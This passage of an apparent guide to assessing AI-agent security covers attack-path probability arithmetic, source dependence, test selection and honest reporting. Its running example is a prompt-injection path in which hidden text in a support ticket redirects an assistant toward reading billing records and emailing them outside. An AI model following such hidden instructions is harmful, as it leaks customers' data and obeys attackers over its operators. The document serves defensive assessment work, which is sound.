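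### Steps that stand or fall together

Suppose a path has three steps and the assessor gives each an 80% chance of being open. The whole path has a 51% chance of being open if the steps are independent, but the chance could be anywhere from 40% to 80% if they are not.

The chance that all three steps are open is highest, at 80%, when the same cause closes all of them, such as one administrator who secured either everything or nothing. It is lowest, at 40%, when no two steps are ever closed together, because each is then closed in a different 20% of cases. In general, the chance that the whole path is open can't exceed that of its least likely step, and can't be less than 1 minus the sum of the chances that each step is closed.

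*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this lower limit with simple multiplication. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. For a safety case fragment with seven parts, both methods require about 99.3% confidence in every part to reach 95% overall. The paper describes the lower limit as assuming independence, which seems to be a mistake, because the limit holds however the parts depend on each other. The limit is exact when two parts can never be wrong at once, and independence doesn't rule that out.

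Their arithmetic also applies to attack paths, but there the cautious figure is 80%, not the "conservative" 40%. A low figure is cautious in a safety case, where all the claims must hold for the system to be safe. In an attack path, all the steps must work for the attacker to succeed, so a low figure makes the system look safer, and an assessor who used 40% would be choosing the most reassuring number available.

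For the support assistant, the dependence between steps 3 and 4 matters little. Whatever it is, the chance that both steps are open is between 20% and 30% before the test message and between 85% and 90% afterwards. The range would be much wider for a longer path with probabilities closer to 50%.

Multiplication is also exact for dependent steps if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded:

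P(all three) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2)

*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks through an assistant's stored memories, calculates its end-to-end rates this way. It measures how often the attack gets a memory stored, how often the assistant retrieves that memory once stored, and how often it uses the memory once retrieved. The assessor could do the same for the support assistant by measuring the email step only in runs where the hidden instruction had already produced a billing record.

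### Sources that repeat one another

Suppose the vendor's brochure also says that the email tool blocks outside addresses. If the brochure and the operator were independent and equally reliable, the second statement would lower the chance that the filter is missing from 30% to 15%, and the chance that the path exists from 27% to 14%.

But if the operator took the statement from the brochure, the assessor should stay at 30%. The operator would have repeated the brochure whether or not the filter works, so the repetition doesn't change the odds that the filter works. Matsuoka codes his sources on the same principle, and a secondary report does not raise the level of the event it describes.

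Copying is often partial. An operator may have read the brochure and then glanced at the settings. The operator's statement then adds some evidence to the brochure's, but less than an independent statement would. The assessor can ask how each source got its information, and look for shared wording or errors. If two accounts contain the same misspelt setting name, one was probably copied from the other, or both from a third.

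The assessor's own evidence can overlap in the same way. A permissions export and an architecture diagram may look like two grounds for step 3, but if an engineer drew the diagram from the export, a mistake in the export also appears in the diagram.

### Three simple rules and where they fail

Inferred evidence can be better than observed evidence, so a quick rule that always ranks observed evidence higher is not a reliable substitute for these calculations. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a hidden instruction could make the assistant fetch another customer's record. In 20 test tickets, the assistant fetched only the sender's own records, but none of the tickets asked for anyone else's. The tool's code accepts any customer number the model supplies. The assessor's reading of the code is an inference, but it is much better evidence about what an attacker could do than the observed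 test results.

Another way to rate the whole path is to give it the confidence of its weakest step. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety arguments, calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon. This rule ranks a path of ten independent steps at 90% each above a path with one step at 70% and no doubt about the rest. But the first path has a 35% chance of being open and the second has 70%, so an assessor following the rule would choose the wrong path. *Assurance 2.0* also notes that 15 to 25 "high" ratings multiplied together might come to only "medium". The weakest step's confidence is still useful as an upper limit for the whole path.

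Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. If all three steps at 80% depend on one unverified fact, such as which account runs the tools, the path has an 80% chance, but multiplying gives 51%. The result also depends on how finely the assessor divides the path. Step 3, for example, depends on three conditions in the tool's code and settings. An assessor who gave each condition 90% and multiplied would get 73% for the step instead of 90%, without learning anything new.

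Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found a large discrepancy of this kind in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They multiplied estimated success rates for the phases of an attack on a company network and got 8.4%. Complete runs gave 60% for what they describe as the same quantity, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finishing 6 of 10 attempts at AISI's simulated 32-step attack. They leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. Part of it may come from the simulation, which fixes how the attacker gets in, but leaving the entry phase out of the product raises it only to about 14%. Ten runs is a small sample, but even the low end of a 95% interval around 6 in 10 is about 31%. The phase estimates came largely from a model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, so they may describe a weaker attacker or a different target. Anterola and colleagues correctly define the phase rates as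 conditional on earlier success, but they also say that they neglect correlation between stages.

*An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026), a case study of control systems for water treatment, still multiplies the published scores of the vulnerabilities along a path. Each score estimates how likely someone is to exploit that vulnerability in the wild, so the product does not measure whether the path exists in a given plant or how often an attempt would succeed there.

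The study then combines several paths to the same target as if they were independent. Suppose two paths share a first step with a 50% chance of being open, and each has its own second step at 80%. Each path then has a 40% chance, and treating them as independent gives a 64% chance that at least one is open. The correct figure is 48%, and it cannot exceed 50% because both paths are closed whenever the shared step is closed. *FASHION* (2019) points out that attack paths often overlap, so the chances of reaching an exploit's prerequisites may not be independent. Graph methods such as the one in *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) distinguish points where an attacker needs all the preceding conditions from points where any one of them is enough. An assessor working by hand can start with the shared step and then combine the steps that follow it.

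### Acting before anyone has tested the path

An operator can close a path before anyone proves that it works. Suppose somebody has a 10% chance of exploiting the support assistant's path in the coming year if it exists, at a cost of $2 million. With a 27% chance that the path exists, the expected loss is about $53,000. If the assistant never needs billing records, removing the permission might cost only $1,000 of an engineer's time. Even if a test message later failed to arrive, the expected loss would be about $1,500, which is still more than the repair would cost, so the repair is worthwhile whatever the test result.

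Matsuoka makes the structural version of this argument with *cut sets*, which are groups of conditions whose removal closes every route to the harm. A defender who removes a condition that every route needs doesn't have to know which routes are real, but removing a condition that only some routes need leaves the others open. For example, removing the billing permission closes every route through the assistant's account, but not a route through a second tool with its own account.

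Some repairs cost much more. Suppose the assistant does need billing records for its ordinary work, and the operator's remaining option is to pay $100,000 a year for a person to approve every outgoing email. That exceeds the expected loss of $53,000, even if approval removed the whole risk. If the test message arrives, the expected loss rises to about $172,000 and approval is worth paying for. The test can change the decision, so it makes sense to run it first.

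Besides wasting money on repairs, false alarms can lead people to ignore warnings or turn off the controls that produce them. Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on two collections of attacks and found that it flagged 65.2% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. Adding such harmless examples to the training data cut the rate to 0.6%, with a modest loss in attack detection on one of the collections. A support desk using the first version would soon have switched it off. Matsuoka expects people to disable or bypass any control that blocks most legitimate work, or to grant broad exceptions to it. An assessor who reports every conceivable path as urgent will probably have trouble getting later findings read.

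Acting early is therefore most justified when the harm is severe and the repair is cheap and easy to reverse. The assessor can recommend such a repair while still listing the path as untested. Neither the repair nor the operator's agreement to it is evidence that the attack would have worked.

### Choosing the next test

Barrett and colleagues propose an order for resolving the doubts in a safety case, based on how much each doubt could change the overall confidence, whether it could undermine the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much work it would take to resolve. An assessor can use much the same considerations for an attack path by working out before each test how its possible results would affect the answer.

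The table starts after the operator's statement, with a 27% chance that the path exists. It assumes that the check of step 3 makes no errors, that the steps fit together, and that the 30% rate from step 2 also holds for the full attack.

| Next test | If it favours the attack | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message to the outside mailbox | 86% (a 30% chance of this result) | Under 1% (70%) |
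| Check how the lookup tool uses its permissions | 30% (90%) | 0% (10%) |
| Run one hostile ticket end to end | Nearly 100% (8%) | 20% (92%) |
| Run ten hostile tickets end to end | Nearly 100% (26%) | 1% (74%) |
| Repeat step 2 another 20 times | 27% | 27% |

Sending the message to the outside mailbox is the best first test, because it takes little work and either result would greatly change the assessor's confidence in the whole path. Checking the lookup tool will most likely confirm what the assessor already believes. Twenty more trials of step 2 would narrow the interval around its success rate, but the assessor already knows that the step can work.

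One end-to-end ticket has a 92% chance of failing, and a failure would leave a good deal of doubt because a ticket fails 70% of the time even when the path is open. Ten tickets are about as informative as the test message, but they take longer to prepare, they need a dummy billing record and a reset copy, and someone has to read each trace. However, they are the only test in the table that checks whether the steps fit together.

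A sensible assessor would therefore send the message first and stop if the filter blocks it under the conditions an attacker would face. If the message arrives, the assessor can prepare the end-to-end tickets, with the operator's consent and a dummy record in place of real billing data. If one attempt then succeeded and the trace showed every intermediate event, the assessor would have directly observed the whole path in the test copy, rather than only having shown that each step was feasible separately.

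## Reporting a finding without overstatement

An assessor may have to report on the support assistant before anyone has sent the test message or run a hostile ticket end to end. At that point, the assessor has seen two steps of the attack path work, inferred another from a permission setting, and heard from the operator that a filter prevents one more. Readers will use the finding to decide whether to repair the system, test it further or leave it alone, so they need to see how much of the path is still uncertain.

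### The parts of a finding

Most findings about an attack path need nine parts:

1. the claim, in a sentence or two that go no further than the evidence;
2. the steps of the path, each with its label, its source and how that source knows;
3. the version and configuration of the system that the assessor tested;
4. the number of trials and control runs, and what counted as a success;
5. the assumptions that nobody has checked;
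6. what nobody has tested;
7. the severity if the path works;
8. the confidence that it works, with the reason;
9. the results that would change the conclusion.

Two recent papers propose similar lists. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, designs a monitor that checks agents' actions against rules, such as getting a person's approval before using a powerful tool. Each finding records the time window, the expected event, the records observed, the deviation, the supporting material, the evidence status, the impact, the assumptions and a limitation. It may also include a hypothesis about the deviation's origin, but only if there is an identifiable untrusted source, evidence that its content reached the agent, and a chronologically possible path from that source to the deviation. These findings need a time window because they concern past events, whereas an assessor's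 finding about what could happen needs a version and configuration instead.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* lists nine minimum elements. Most of them describe the attack: the threat model, the surface the attacker can influence, the scenario, the resulting behaviour, and how reproducible it was. The list also requires an *operational objective*, meaning the outcome the system is supposed to protect, and an explanation of how the attack violated it. For the support assistant, the objective might be that billing records reach only the customer concerned and authorised staff. Stating the objective stops the assessor from presenting odd behaviour as a breach when it didn't violate that objective.

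The same paper sorts results into five outcomes. *Confirmed penetration* requires a demonstrated violation of the objective. *Conditional penetration* is a violation that occurs only under particular settings or permissions. *Behavioural susceptibility* means that an attacker has influenced the system but has not yet violated an objective. The other two are an ordinary model failure with no feasible attacker, and no observed penetration in the scenarios tested. The support assistant's result is behavioural susceptibility because the hidden text changed what the assistant wrote in a ticket's notes, but no billing record was sent anywhere.

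The nine elements suit a demonstrated attack better than a partly tested attack path. None of them records who supplied the evidence for each step or separately lists what remains untested.

### Severity and evidence as separate entries

Brömme separates evidence status from impact because strong evidence of a minor deviation is different from weak evidence of a destructive one. He suggests sorting findings by impact and showing the evidence status next to each.

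Suppose the assessor combines high severity and low confidence into a "medium" rating for the support assistant. A minor but well-proven problem, such as an assistant that can be made to write rude notes, might also get "medium". The shared rating hides that the minor problem needs a repair, while the billing path needs either a simple precaution or a test message.

Evidence status isn't the probability that someone has compromised the agent. Complete logs might firmly establish that no approval was recorded before a payment, but someone could have approved it by telephone. Brömme presents a conceptual design and hasn't tested whether analysts make better decisions with it.

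The severity of a violation is a good reason to act on less evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger. One odd output is equally weak evidence of a billing leak and of a rude note, even though the leak would be worse. *Rethinking Penetration Testing* is less careful on this point when it says that a finding based on one anomalous output is weak unless the violation is severe and the attacker's path is clear. Of those two conditions, only the clear path supports the finding.

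### Making "unknown" an allowed answer

A form that offers only "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable" pushes the assessor into a guess. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTriage*, built a program that diagnoses what an agent did and has to answer "Unknown / Insufficient Trace" when required evidence is missing. It works roughly like this:

1. Before the run, someone writes down which actions are authorised.
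2. The program converts the agent's trace into standard events and joins each tool request to its result through a shared identifier.
3. It selects the latest completed action with an outside effect and follows recorded links back to the input.
4. It compares the action with the written policy.
5. It attaches to every claim the events that support it, and withholds claims that have no support.

In the paper's main example, a prompt asks an agent to write to a protected file. The program cites the request to the tool as evidence that the agent tried to write a file, and the result as evidence that the write took place. To claim that the attack succeeded, it cites the prompt as well. Without the result, the program would not report that the write took place. It also does not claim that the written text came from the prompt, although the two match, because the software running the agent recorded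 no link between them.

An assessor can apply the same discipline by hand, by noting beside each claim the trace entry that supports it.

The researchers tested the program on 120 cases from five agent frameworks, with reference answers from human annotators. It got the whole diagnosis right, including the evidence, in 103 cases. In six more, the diagnosis was right but lacked proper support. An AI judge with the same input and output format got 82 cases fully right. About 3.6% of the program's claims had no support in the records, and removing its evidence check raised that rate by 8.6 percentage points.

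These were controlled cases with harmless stand-ins for files and messages. The program does not use a language model, so anyone with the same trace, policy and software version can reproduce its diagnosis. But Ying and colleagues point out that a reproducible diagnosis may still be incomplete, because the trace may miss some of the agent's actions.

For step 4 of the support assistant's path, the right entry for whether email can reach the attacker is "unknown". The only evidence is the operator's statement, which is labeled "cooperatively supplied".

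### Two scales from intelligence work

Intelligence services have for decades judged the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of its information. The Admiralty code, which NATO forces use, gives each report a letter for the source and a digit for the information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the digits from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). A report rated B3 is possibly true and comes from a usually reliable source.

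The code uses F when nobody can judge the source and 6 when nobody can judge the information. The operator's statement about the filter might be rated B6 if the operator's earlier answers had proved correct. That rating is fairer than AIRQ's rule, which scores a defence without evidence as absent. However, B6 doesn't record how the operator knows, so the finding still needs that detail in words.

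US Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for intelligence analysis, separates likelihood from confidence. Its likelihood terms have numerical ranges, such as 20–45% for "unlikely" and 55–80% for "likely". Confidence refers to the basis for the judgement. The directive prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them.

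The earlier estimate gave a 27% chance that the support assistant's path exists. In the directive's terms, the assessor could write: "The path is unlikely to work (20–45%). Confidence in this judgement is low, because it depends on an unsupported statement from the operator." The second sentence is useful because one easy test could move the estimate to 86% or below 1%. If the 27% came from a long series of careful tests, the assessor would use the same likelihood term but report much higher confidence.

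### Confidence in vulnerability scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 included an optional metric called Report Confidence. According to CERT/CC's *Report Confidence*, the metric measured confidence that the vulnerability exists and the credibility of the known technical details. "Unknown" applied when reports pointed to a flaw but its cause was unclear or disputed. "Reasonable" applied when significant details were public but researchers lacked full confidence in the cause. "Confirmed" was the highest value.

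The metric had little effect on the score. An "Unknown" rating multiplied it by 0.92, so a flaw scored at 9.0 fell only to 8.3. A reader who saw 8.3 also couldn't tell a doubtful report of a very severe flaw from a confirmed report of a slightly less severe one.

Version 4.0 of CVSS dropped the Report Confidence metric. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the non-profit that manages CVSS, lists it as retired with only the remark "usually C", meaning that the value was usually "Confirmed". This suggests that the metric seldom distinguished one flaw from another. *CVSS V4.0* from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, instead explains the change as a way to bring down scores that were too high. Removing Report Confidence cannot have that effect, because the metric could only lower a score. FIRST mentions the concern about high scores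 when discussing the threat metrics as a group, and INCIBE may have applied it to the removal by mistake.

Vendors often confirm published software flaws, so "usually C" is a plausible assumption for those flaws. It is a much worse one for the support assistant, where the assessor has confirmed only half the steps.

CVSS 4.0 usefully requires a score's name to show which groups of metrics went into it. CVSS-B uses only the flaw's basic properties, while CVSS-BTE also includes threats and the organisation's environment. The suffix stays with the number when someone copies the score into another document, though readers have to know what the letters mean. FIRST also warns that the basic score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk.

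AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents from the security organisation OWASP, takes a CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it for features such as autonomy, memory and access to tools. In version 0.8 the formula is

AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

where C is the CVSS score, F is the sum of ten factors from 0 to 1, T depends on whether an exploit exists, and M depends on the protections. The formula has no term for confidence in the finding, but evidence affects both T and M.

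T is 1.00 for a flaw that attackers are using, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97, so a flaw inferred from code gets the same T as a demonstrated one unless the assessor changes it. OWASP argues that attacks on agents are often written in plain language and need little work to reuse. This is a reasonable argument about step 2 of the support assistant's path, but it doesn't support steps 3 and 4.

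M has a larger effect. Suppose the billing path has a CVSS score of 7.0, the ten factors add up to 5, and T is left at its default.

| What the assessor can show about the filter | M | AIVSS score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the operator's word (default) | 1.00 | 8.5 | High |
| It exists, but nobody has validated it | 0.83 | 7.0 | High |
| It works and is consistently enforced | 0.67 | 5.7 | Medium |

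OWASP's score, like AIRQ's, doesn't distinguish a missing filter from a good one that nobody has tested. OWASP treats the single number as the main result and makes reporting its inputs optional. For a partly tested path, the assessor should always report the inputs, along with a separate statement of confidence.

### How people interpret the labels

Experiments on older labels give some reason to doubt that readers will interpret new ones correctly. Samet (1975), in *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence*, asked US Army intelligence officers what probabilities they took Admiralty-type ratings to mean. Their interpretations of the same rating varied widely, and the rating of the information influenced them more than the rating of its source. If readers of security assessments behave similarly, a note that a claim came from the operator may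 influence them less than the claim itself.

In *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, Irwin and Mandel (2019) reviewed systems for rating intelligence reports but didn't run their own experiment. They argue that vague terms and unclear criteria allow two analysts to rate the same report differently. For example, there is no agreement on how often a source must be right to count as "usually reliable".

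The best evidence on wording comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns a numerical range to terms such as "very likely". Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, tested members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, but they came closer to the official meaning when the sentence gave the range beside the term. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, found in an experiment that a separate table of definitions helped readers less than numbers in the sentence.

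None of these studies tested the labels "observed", "inferred" and "cooperatively supplied", and security staff may read more carefully than the public. Still, the results suggest that defining labels only at the front of a report won't prevent misreading. The sentence next to the label should contain the important facts, such as "6 of 20 trials on a test copy". An assessor can also give the draft to a colleague who didn't work on it and ask which steps somebody has seen happen. If the colleague includes the email, the wording needs to change.

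### Wording for each kind of evidence

Overstatement often comes from the verb. A report can say "The assistant can read billing records" whether someone saw the assistant read them or inferred it from a permission setting.

| Evidence | Wording that matches it | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | "In 6 of 20 trials on the test copy, the assistant followed the hidden instruction." | "The assistant obeys hidden instructions." |
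| Inferred | "The account's permissions allow it to read billing records. Nobody has tested whether the assistant can do so." | "The assistant has access to all billing data." |
| Cooperatively supplied, no basis given | "The operator states that a filter prevents this. It gave no basis, and the assessor has not tested the filter." | "A filter prevents this." |
| Cooperatively supplied, from a log | "An extract from the operator's mail log lists refused messages. The assessor did not see the full log." | "Logs confirm that the filter works." |
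| Cooperatively supplied, from the assistant | "When asked, the assistant answered that it had no tool for outside email." | "The assistant has no tool for outside email." |

An assessor who writes "confirmed" or "verified" needs to state who checked the finding and how. "It was confirmed that the filter is active" could mean that the assessor tested the filter or telephoned the operator. A sentence with a named subject, such as "The operator's engineer read the rules on Monday", is less ambiguous. "Admitted" and "acknowledged" make the operator's statement sound like a concession, so "stated" is safer.

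*Rethinking Penetration Testing* also warns against phrases such as "the model was fooled". They leave out what the attacker did, which behaviour resulted and why it mattered.

### The support-assistant finding, written twice

An overstated version might read:

> Critical: attackers can steal customers' billing data through the support assistant. Testing confirmed that the assistant obeys malicious instructions hidden in tickets, with a 30% success rate. It has full access to billing records and can email them to any address. The operator is aware of the issue and relies on a filter.

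Someone could trace every sentence to something in the assessor's notes, but the paragraph describes an attack that nobody has seen. An accurate version is longer:

> Hidden text in a ticket can redirect the support assistant, but a possible path from there to billing records is untested. The assessor observed that an outsider can put text in a ticket by filing one from an outside account and seeing the text arrive. The assessor also observed a test copy of the assistant follow a hidden instruction to copy a line into the ticket's notes in 6 of 20 trials, compared with 0 of 20 without the hidden text. The attached record gives the test copy's model, system prompt, tools and settings, which the assessor has not compared with the live system. The assessor inferred from the account's permissions that the assistant may be able to read billing records, assuming that the lookup tool runs under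 that account, accepts requests for billing records and meets no other check. Whether the email tool can reach the attacker's address is unknown. The only evidence is cooperatively supplied: the operator states that a filter prevents this, but gave no basis and no list of exceptions. Severity is high if the path works and an attacker can choose which customer's records the assistant retrieves. Confidence that the path works is low because nobody has tested billing lookups or outside email. Other hidden instructions and the full path in a single run are also untested. If the filter blocks a harmless message under the conditions an attacker would face, the path ends there. If the message arrives, confidence rises and the next test is a full run with a dummy billing record. The assessor recommends removing the billing permission now if the assistant doesn't need it.

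Each change corrects a specific claim.

| Overstated wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Critical" | The word gives a severity with no confidence beside it, and the severity depends on an unchecked detail of the lookup tool. |
| "attackers can steal customers' billing data" | Nobody has seen the assistant retrieve a billing record or send one out. |
| "Testing confirmed" | The tests covered steps 1 and 2, but the reader will assume that they covered the theft. |
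| "30% success rate" | This is the rate at which one instruction in one ticket got a line copied into a note. With 20 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. |
| "has full access to billing records" | The account has permission. Nobody has checked what the tool does with it. |
| "can email them to any address" | The assessor has no evidence for this. The only statement on the subject points the other way. |
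| "is aware of the issue" | The operator said that a filter blocks the path. |

The accurate version still recommends a repair. An assessor who worries that a cautious finding will be ignored can make the recommendation more prominent without overstating the evidence.

### Understatement

A finding can also mislead by making the evidence sound weaker or the system safer than it is:

> Low: theoretical prompt injection in the support assistant. Success was inconsistent, a filter is in place, and there is no evidence of exploitation.

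Calling step 2 "theoretical" is wrong, because the assessor saw it work six times. "Inconsistent" describes the 30% rate accurately, but an attacker who can file ten tickets may need only one success. "A filter is in place" presents the operator's statement as fact. A rating of "low" probably reflects the assessor's doubts about the path, but a leak of billing records would be just as harmful if those doubts were wrong.

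The strength of a finding of "no evidence of exploitation" depends on whether anyone could have found such evidence. Brömme therefore judges visibility separately. When the monitor finds no record of an expected event, it labels the event *Unobserved* only if every required source was running and covered that kind of event, the records have no known gap for the period, and no doubts remain about identities or times. Otherwise it labels the event *Unknown*. Even *Unobserved* doesn't prove that the event never happened, because someone could have acted outside the recorded systems.

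The same test applies to a search for past attacks. Suppose the support assistant has had its billing permission for six months, but the operator keeps mail logs for only 30 days, without message contents. The operator searches the logs for unusual recipients and finds none. An attacker who filed a ticket would have received the stolen record as a reply to that ticket, so the message would look like ordinary customer service. The search would have been very unlikely to find such an attack, even in the 30 days it covered.

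An accurate finding would read: "The operator searched 30 days of mail logs for unusual recipients and reports finding none. The search could not detect billing data in replies to customers, and no logs exist for the previous five months." If nobody has searched, the assessor should write that instead of "no evidence".

Reports of tests that found no failure need similarly careful wording. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing*, the outcome "no observed penetration" applies only to the tested scenarios under the stated assumptions, and doesn't establish that the system is secure. Instead of "The assistant resisted prompt injection", a report should therefore say "One hidden instruction failed in all 20 trials" and give the assistant's version and, ideally, the upper bound of 14% on that instruction's success rate.

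### Summaries that drop the labels

Most people who hear about a finding won't read all of it. A manager may see one sentence, a ticketing system may store the title and a score, and a presentation may show only a coloured box. The labels and conditions usually disappear first because they take up the most space.

The assessor can reduce the damage by writing the short versions of the finding too. For the support assistant, one sentence is enough: "Hidden text in a ticket redirected the assistant in 6 of 20 trials on a test copy, but nobody has tested whether this could expose billing records." If there is only room for a title, "Untested path from support tickets to billing records" is better than "Billing data leak". If a database has a single severity field, the assessor can put "untested path" in the title so that it appears wherever the score does.

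A count of supported steps is a poor summary of a finding because the attack fails if the one unsupported step is closed. "Three of four steps supported" wrongly suggests 75% confidence. Brömme defines a similar ratio for expected events and warns against treating it as proof that a process was complete or correct. He also reports unknown events separately, so that readers can distinguish a missing observation from a contradiction.

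Using AI to summarize a finding carries an additional risk, because the evidence for step 2 includes the hidden instruction and an AI system given the whole finding may follow it. Brömme raises the same concern about AI monitors that read material from the agents they watch. The assessor can describe the instruction in the main text and keep the exact wording in a separate file that AI tools don't process by default.

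Later tests can also make a summary inaccurate. The original summary will understate the danger if the test message later arrives, and overstate it if the filter blocks the message. Brömme gives findings a status such as provisional, corroborated, superseded or withdrawn, and keeps the earlier record when the status changes. For the support assistant, the assessor could mark the first version "provisional", add the date and the next planned test, and send the update to everyone who received the original summary.
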